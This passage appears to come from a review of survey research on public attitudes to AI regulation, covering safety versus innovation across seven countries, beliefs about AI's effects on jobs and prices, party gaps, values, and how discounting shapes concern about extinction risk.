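### Safety or innovation in seven countries

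The conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, described earlier, tests support for innovation more fairly because it presents innovation as a goal rather than as something to sacrifice. At least 2,000 adults took part in each of the seven countries. Before comparing proposals, they read short texts on the benefits and risks of AI at work, in policing and in war.

The 12-point advantage of proposals that aimed at safety understates the preference a little, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. In the rest, the safety proposal must have won about 61% of the time:

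0.5 + 0.06 ÷ 0.57 = 0.61

That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the 80% to 9% split in Gallup's poll. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large as the preference for safety.

| Country | Average support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Preference for safety | Who should write the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
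| China | 5.59 | Not statistically significant | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Governments | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

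Chinese respondents were the most supportive of regulation but had no clear preference for safety over innovation, so people can support regulation without favoring caution. People in the two countries with the most advanced AI were the least interested in international rules, perhaps because they have the most to lose by sharing control.

Perceived risk and unpredictability predicted how strongly people preferred safety, while views of international cooperation predicted the level at which they wanted AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether a person's country should work with others to solve global problems "even if this reduces" its sovereignty. People who agreed had a sizable preference for international AI rules, and people who disagreed had essentially none.

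The gap between safety and innovation also varied with social position, and was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Well-off people may expect more of the gains from AI and fewer of the losses, so they would lose more from a rule that delayed it. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and didn't ask respondents what financial gains or losses they expected.

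### Who gains and who loses

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a study by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues later published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, examines beliefs about who will win and lose from AI. The team surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians through the polling company YouGov in November 2023, asking whether AI would help workers or replace them and how it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality.

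The team then used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population contains a few hidden types of people, each with its own probability of giving each answer. They found that four types best accounted for the combinations of answers in the data. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) calls these types Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains. Complementers think AI will make workers more capable, and Substituters think it will replace them.

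Substituters were significantly more likely to support heavy AI regulation, taxes on automation and limits on immigration. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay job losses, while optimists prefer help with adapting, such as retraining. Magistro reports that the types also predict how people vote, but gives no figure for how strongly they predict votes or policy preferences. Because the survey was done at one time, it can't show whether beliefs about AI led people to a party or the party shaped their beliefs.

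These beliefs are partly about facts, because AI will either replace most workers in an occupation or it won't. They also affect how heavy a policy's cost seems. A Substituter expects delaying AI to save jobs at little cost, while a Complementer expects it to mean lower wages and higher prices for longer. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues) reports an experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada that varied AI's effects on jobs and prices. A summary of the results suggests that prices, as well as jobs, may be an important source of public support or backlash (Magistro and colleagues). If so, a poll that warned of higher prices might find less support for slowing AI than one that warned of slower innovation.

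The two parties are closer on helping workers adapt. In another part of this research, 6,000 Americans and Canadians read about jobs lost to AI or to offshoring, and retraining was by far the most popular response across party lines (Northeastern University). Politicians may weigh these options differently from voters. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and finds that the two groups differ systematically in how they think AI will affect firms, consumers and workers.

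Magistro describes beliefs about what AI will do, not when it will do it. A Substituter could expect AI to replace most workers in five years or in fifty, and someone with a very short timeline could be a Complementer. Adding a question about timing to this survey would show whether Substituters with short timelines want stricter rules than those with long ones.

### Party and the role of the state

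Some party differences in the AI Policy Institute's June survey are larger than the institute reports. It calls party differences negligible and gives the widest as 11 points, on limits on sharing AI with adversaries, but 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, a gap of 17 points.

The next table converts such gaps into the share of variance in support that party explains. With equal numbers from each party, that share is the square of half the gap, divided by p × (1 − p), where p is average support. The table includes a Fox News (2026) question about whether to coordinate with other countries or act independently.

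| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute) | 88% | 83% | 0.5% |
| Limits on sharing AI with adversaries (AI Policy Institute) | 61% | 72% | 1.4% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 88% | 79% | 1.5% |
| Ban rather than no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 73% | 56% | 3.2% |
| Coordinate with other countries (Fox News) | about 60% | about 40% | 4% |
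| Develop AI with a broad group of allies (Gallup) | 58% | 30% | 8% |

Party therefore explains little about whether Americans want safeguards, but more about whether they support bans and foreign cooperation. The gap between the parties also depends on the benefit a question mentions. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of government tests for national security risks (65% to 56%), but less likely to prefer a review modelled on drug approval (64% to 76%), although both the tests and the review happen before release. Other surveys also found demand for rules across party lines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) surveyed nearly 6,200 people, largely in Republican states, and most wanted strong measures.

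Elected officials differ more by party than voters do. In Hatz and colleagues' surveys of local officials, Republicans' predicted support was 0.3 to 0.4 points lower, on a scale from −2 to 2, for rules on safe AI, audits of hiring software, limits on AI in parole decisions and a robot tax. Officials deal with government spending and regulation in their work, so they may apply their general principles to AI more consistently.

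Views on the role of the state predict policy preferences only weakly. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions, on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. On the seven-point regulation scale, people on the left scored 0.09 points above those in the centre and people on the right scored 0.04 below, and neither difference was statistically significant. The gap linked to perceived risk, described earlier, was 0.63 points. Ideology also made little difference to whether people wanted governments or firms in charge. These averages over seven countries could hide opposite patterns, though, since left and right don't mean the same thing in China and the United States.

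### Technology, caution and future generations

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured several values at once, in surveys from spring 2021. In O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, the main sample is 3,524 American adults. Four questions measured each of four values:

- individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society;
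- egalitarianism, a preference for more equality between groups;
- techno-scepticism, which includes worry about where technology is leading;
- risk aversion, a tendency to avoid small risks even at the cost of larger benefits.

The team fitted a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together, in which values affect how much people expect to gain from AI, and both affect support for using and regulating it. Values strongly predicted attitudes to AI, and the model fitted less well when the team removed the direct effects of values. However, the team assumed the direction of the effects, and a model with some of them reversed could fit just as well.

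People who expected AI to benefit them or society were more supportive of using it, but no less supportive of governing it. This suggests that many of them don't expect regulation to reduce those benefits much, since otherwise they would probably want fewer rules. The finding also fits the polls in which people accept slower AI development.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 master's students in computing, most of whom worked in technology. On standardised scales, the students were 0.53 less individualistic and 0.51 less techno-sceptical than the public. Yet the two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale. If individualism lowers support for regulation and techno-scepticism raises it, these differences could cancel out, leaving the two groups with similar levels of support for different reasons.

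The risk aversion questions concern everyday life, and someone who drives carefully may still accept a small chance of a global catastrophe in return for great wealth. Voters also don't seem to give the danger of extinction much weight. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). One quarter of all voters expected extinction and didn't name AI, so about 7% of those who expected extinction did name it (2 points out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding could explain that difference. Some voters who expected extinction but didn't name AI may think it will happen only in the distant future or that nothing can prevent it, and others may not have answered seriously.

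How much someone cares about the distant future is a value. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) developed a scale for longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters greatly. High scorers worried more about human extinction and supported policies to protect future generations more strongly. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of concern for future generations in the general population. Nobody seems to have used either measure in a survey on AI policy, or asked in such a survey what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for a stated benefit. The AIMS survey asked whether AI may harm future generations, which measures a belief about the danger, not how much respondents care about those generations.

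Economic theory suggests that concern for the future could matter a great deal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much consumption an imaginary planner, acting for everyone, would give up every year to avoid extinction. The planner would give up at least 70% to remove an immediate 10% risk, however patient it was. A patient planner would also give up a large share to avoid extinction in 100 years, but one that discounts future well-being by 5% a year would give up less than 35%.

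The same arithmetic shows that the effect of a timeline can depend on how much a person discounts the future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a disaster 10 years away counts for about 61% as much as an immediate one, and a disaster 50 years away for about 8%. At 0.1% a year, the figures are 99% and 95%. Moving the expected date from 50 years away to 10 would therefore make the danger count more than seven times as much at the higher rate, but only 4% more at the lower one. A survey that measured both timelines and discount rates could test whether timelines predict support for a pause mainly among people who care little about the distant future.
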